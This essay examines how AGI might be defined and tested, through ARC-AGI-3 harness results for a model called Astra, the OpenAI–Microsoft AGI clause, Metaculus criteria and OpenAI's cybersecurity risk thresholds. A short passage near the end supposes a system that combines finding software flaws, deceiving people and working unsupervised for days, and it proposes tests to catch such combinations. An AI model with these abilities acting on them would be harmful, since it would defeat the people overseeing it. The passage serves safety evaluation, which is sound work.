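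Results from older models may not apply to newer ones. GPT-4.5 passed for human mainly when it played a shy nineteen-year-old, and developers may since have trained models to be more useful in ways that make them seem less human. A dull answer might pass the Lovelace Test simply because designers can rarely explain in detail how a language model produced any particular sentence.

There is partial evidence for some of the ten tasks. Astra's reported work on formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task of converting proofs, and its results on unfamiliar puzzle games are relevant to the video-game task. OpenAI itself reported most of the results in the comparison. The main exception is the puzzle-game results, which an outside organisation produced.

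### The games of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is close to the definition of intelligence given by Chollet, who reviewed the foundation's account of Astra's results. The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and how the game behaves, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. In one game, the player moves through something like a maze with guards and moving patrols.

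As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the games require only basic background knowledge, and people can solve all of them. Before the launch, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among players who completed that level. This baseline excludes players who gave up, so a machine that matches it on every level is probably doing better than a typical player would.

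The benchmark measures efficiency as well as success. If two players finish a level, one in 40 actions and the other in 400, the first has learned the rules from a tenth as much experience. A program that tried every possible move might eventually finish the game, but it would score badly.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models, at 0.50 percent. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Then Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 percent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. All these scores are for games that the foundation doesn't publish.

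ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. But once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. In its best-known runs, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, though those runs used different software from the run that scored 62.7 percent.

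### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, which differ in what they let a model remember from one move to the next:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move.
- The Provider Adapter lets a model use features that its own developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations to make room for new material.

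On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning effort, at a cost of about $26,000. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 99.9 percent for about $19,000. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter.

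OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it said it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at the games when it had solved open problems in mathematics. Sol's official score was 7.8 percent. OpenAI blamed the loss of reasoning between moves and reported that restoring it and condensing old material roughly tripled the score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

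Both sides have a good argument. People playing the same games remember what they were thinking one move ago, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have. But the Standard harness lets the model keep whatever it writes down, and choosing what to write is itself a useful ability. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

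Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had also published the comparison, later pointed out that the two figures came from different harnesses. If one changes the model first, the new model accounts for 54.9 points of the 92.1-point gap and the new harness for 37.2. If one changes the harness first, and OpenAI's tripling of Sol's score also holds on the official games, the new harness adds only about 16 points and the new model adds the remaining 76. There is no single correct division because Astra makes better use of the extra memory than Sol does.

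Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch material gave Astra's score as 98.6 percent in a draft and 99.9 percent on the live site. The choice of effort setting may also explain this discrepancy, since both figures appear in ARC Prize's results for the adapter, the first at "max" effort and the second at "high". A company that tries six effort settings and publishes the best result will tend to report a slightly higher score than a customer gets from any one setting. The difference is trivial here, but on the Standard harness Astra's score ranges from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on the setting.

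So a test result describes a model together with its harness, effort setting and budget. ARC Prize now plans to publish results for both harnesses and label them clearly. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver and a program to predict the patrols' movements. The foundation attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human players had no such tools.

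The adapter score is the relevant result for an employer who is thinking of buying Astra with OpenAI's memory features, while the Standard score is more relevant for a researcher who wants to compare companies' models.

Even a perfect score on both harnesses would not show that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said at the launch that saturating the benchmark, meaning scoring so high that the benchmark can no longer distinguish better systems, would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after Astra's result, since the games are much more orderly than the real world. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself show that a system has crossed into a fundamentally different category of intelligence.

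Johnson is right, but the result still matters. The games were new to the model, people find them manageable, and machines had failed almost completely six months earlier. That failure is no longer a reason to deny that machines can learn unfamiliar tasks.

ARC Prize intends to keep making new benchmarks as models catch up with the old ones. If no one could devise tasks that people find easy and machines fail, that would be good evidence that machines had crossed the threshold. Walsh expects to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. However, one persistent weakness could be enough to keep such tasks possible for years.

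### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI had already made money depend on AGI while researchers were still arguing about how to test for it. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that, instead of building products itself, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Technology that counted as AGI would therefore need separate treatment, so someone would have to decide when OpenAI had it.

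The announcement described an AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person. OpenAI's charter from the previous year had instead stressed autonomy and economically valuable work. A brilliant scientific adviser that never acted without instructions might meet the announcement's description but not the charter's. The contract used nearly the charter's words, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a short item about documents from the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

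By November 2023 OpenAI had stated on its website that the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, VentureBeat reported. Microsoft's licences would not cover a system they judged to be AGI. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called it unusual for a board to decide something so specific but saw no legal obstacle. Earlier that year OpenAI had written that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", which makes AGI an awkward cutoff for a licence.

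OpenAI and Microsoft's definition of AGI based on $100 billion in profits became public in December 2024. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that traces the figure to a 2023 agreement and to the maximum total profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors. The systems only had to be able to generate the money, so the companies could still have disagreed about whether they had that ability.

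In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI no longer had the final decision. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. Its access to confidential research methods would end at that point or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI, so the declaration mattered less than before.

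A panel makes sense because OpenAI would gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* put Microsoft's share at roughly 20 percent of revenue, so if OpenAI earned $50 billion in a year, about $10 billion would depend on the panel's verdict. Transformer also noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. An impartial panel can prevent a biased verdict, but it still needs a definition to apply.

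OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April that the two companies had changed the agreement again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

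The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred from its wording on technology progress that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. This is very probably right, since every term that had depended on AGI now has a calendar date or has disappeared. OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer gives the board the task of deciding when the company has attained AGI.

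The companies' decision to use dates doesn't necessarily mean that AGI can't be defined, even though they had lawyers, experts and billions of dollars at stake. The immediate reason for renegotiating was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, according to a report cited by The Decoder, so the clause may have been only one item in a larger bargain. The new terms still have the advantage that both companies can agree on when 2030 has ended.

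### How Metaculus words its questions

Participants on a forecasting site need to know in advance what they are predicting, so Metaculus defines "AGI" by lists of tests. It has two main questions about when somebody will devise, test and publicly announce such a system.

The easier question is about the first "weakly general" AI. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a competition for chatbots;
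- score at least 90 percent on a difficult set of questions about what pronouns refer to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admission test, from images of the pages and with little practice material;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The harder question omits the word "weakly". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it and, given suitable robotic equipment, assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It must also average at least 90 percent on a large collection of academic questions, with no subject below 75 percent, and solve at least 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

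Both questions require one unified system to have all the abilities. The system should also be able to discuss its own work, for example by explaining an answer or describing what is happening in a game. This rules out four separate programs packaged together, but not necessarily programs connected by a router that reliably sends each task to the right one.

Requiring a system to pass several tests does give a date for the threshold, but it is the date of the last test. Suppose a system can meet the first three conditions in 2025 and the fourth in 2026, but nobody tries it on the old video game until 2028. A strict reading gives 2028, although the system could have passed two years earlier. Old tests can also stop being informative or disappear, as the Loebner competition has. The Metaculus questions are useful for comparing forecasts over time, but someone who reads only the headline may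 think Metaculus is predicting the arrival of a mind, when the conditions concern pronouns, a video game and two examinations.

### Limits for one dangerous ability

AI companies use more specific thresholds for safety. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels for three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In the 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

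In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it declared Astra its first model to reach that level and gave only a small group of testers full access to its cyber abilities. Two days later it began the general release with a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI could take these steps without deciding whether Astra was AGI, and Brockman's remarks about the AGI era didn't change what the framework required.

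This approach creates the opposite conflict of interest from the old contract, under which declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. Declaring a model Critical creates obligations, delays products and may frighten customers, so a company may be tempted to decide that its model falls just short. To its credit, OpenAI made the declaration anyway, but outside evaluators would make future verdicts easier to trust.

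Safety tests also need a different harness from fair comparisons. A company that wants to know whether a model is dangerous should test it with the best tools an attacker could plausibly build, even if rival models don't have them. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured something dangerous and the limit had been 50 percent, Astra at low effort would have seemed safe on the Standard harness, where it scored 17.5 percent, but would have exceeded the limit with the adapter, where it scored 98 percent.

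### One verdict or several dates

A single verdict on generality has to serve people who need different amounts of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a system has crossed some line, *C* the cost of acting when it hasn't, and *L* the loss from failing to act when it has. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*).

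If unnecessary safeguards would cost £10 million and a missed danger would cost £490 million, the company's safety team should act as soon as *p* exceeds 2 percent. If two firms are deciding whether a payment is due, and a mistake in either direction would cost £10 million, the payment should be made only once *p* exceeds 50 percent. When the same evidence puts *p* at 20 percent in both cases, the safety team should act but the firms shouldn't pay, so an announcement that the system is or isn't AGI would mislead one of them.

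Separate thresholds avoid this because each can have its own standard of evidence and action. They also suit systems whose abilities are uneven. A model can need protection against hackers long before anyone would trust it to run an office, and a school can use it for mathematics while it still fails to retain information about pupils.

OpenAI's aims have also moved some way in this direction. The Decoder reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would rather set a March 2028 target for an AI researcher than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". But they also said they would define "AI researcher" when the time comes, so the target is no easier to check than AGI was.

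The main weakness of separate thresholds is that they cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. A list that covers biology, hacking and self-improvement will miss a danger that depends on something else, such as thousands of agents coordinating with one another. Separate thresholds can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities. Suppose the limit is 80 points each for finding software flaws, deceiving people and working unsupervised for days. A system that scores 75 on all three stays under every limit, but it may be more dangerous than one that scores 85 on the first and 10 on the others.

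Testers can partly solve this by setting tasks that need all three abilities at once, such as a complete simulated attack. A broad index of capability could also help, even if nobody treats a particular score as the threshold for AGI. A regulator might require a company to repeat every safety test whenever its best model gains five points on such an index, because a large general improvement may bring abilities that nobody was looking for. This rule would require much less agreement than deciding whether a model is AGI.

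The rules also have to specify who runs each test, with which harness, and by what date. Otherwise a company can avoid being found above a threshold by not running the tests. Astra had already been released to customers when AGI Society found that parts of the case for calling it AGI relied on tests of older models.
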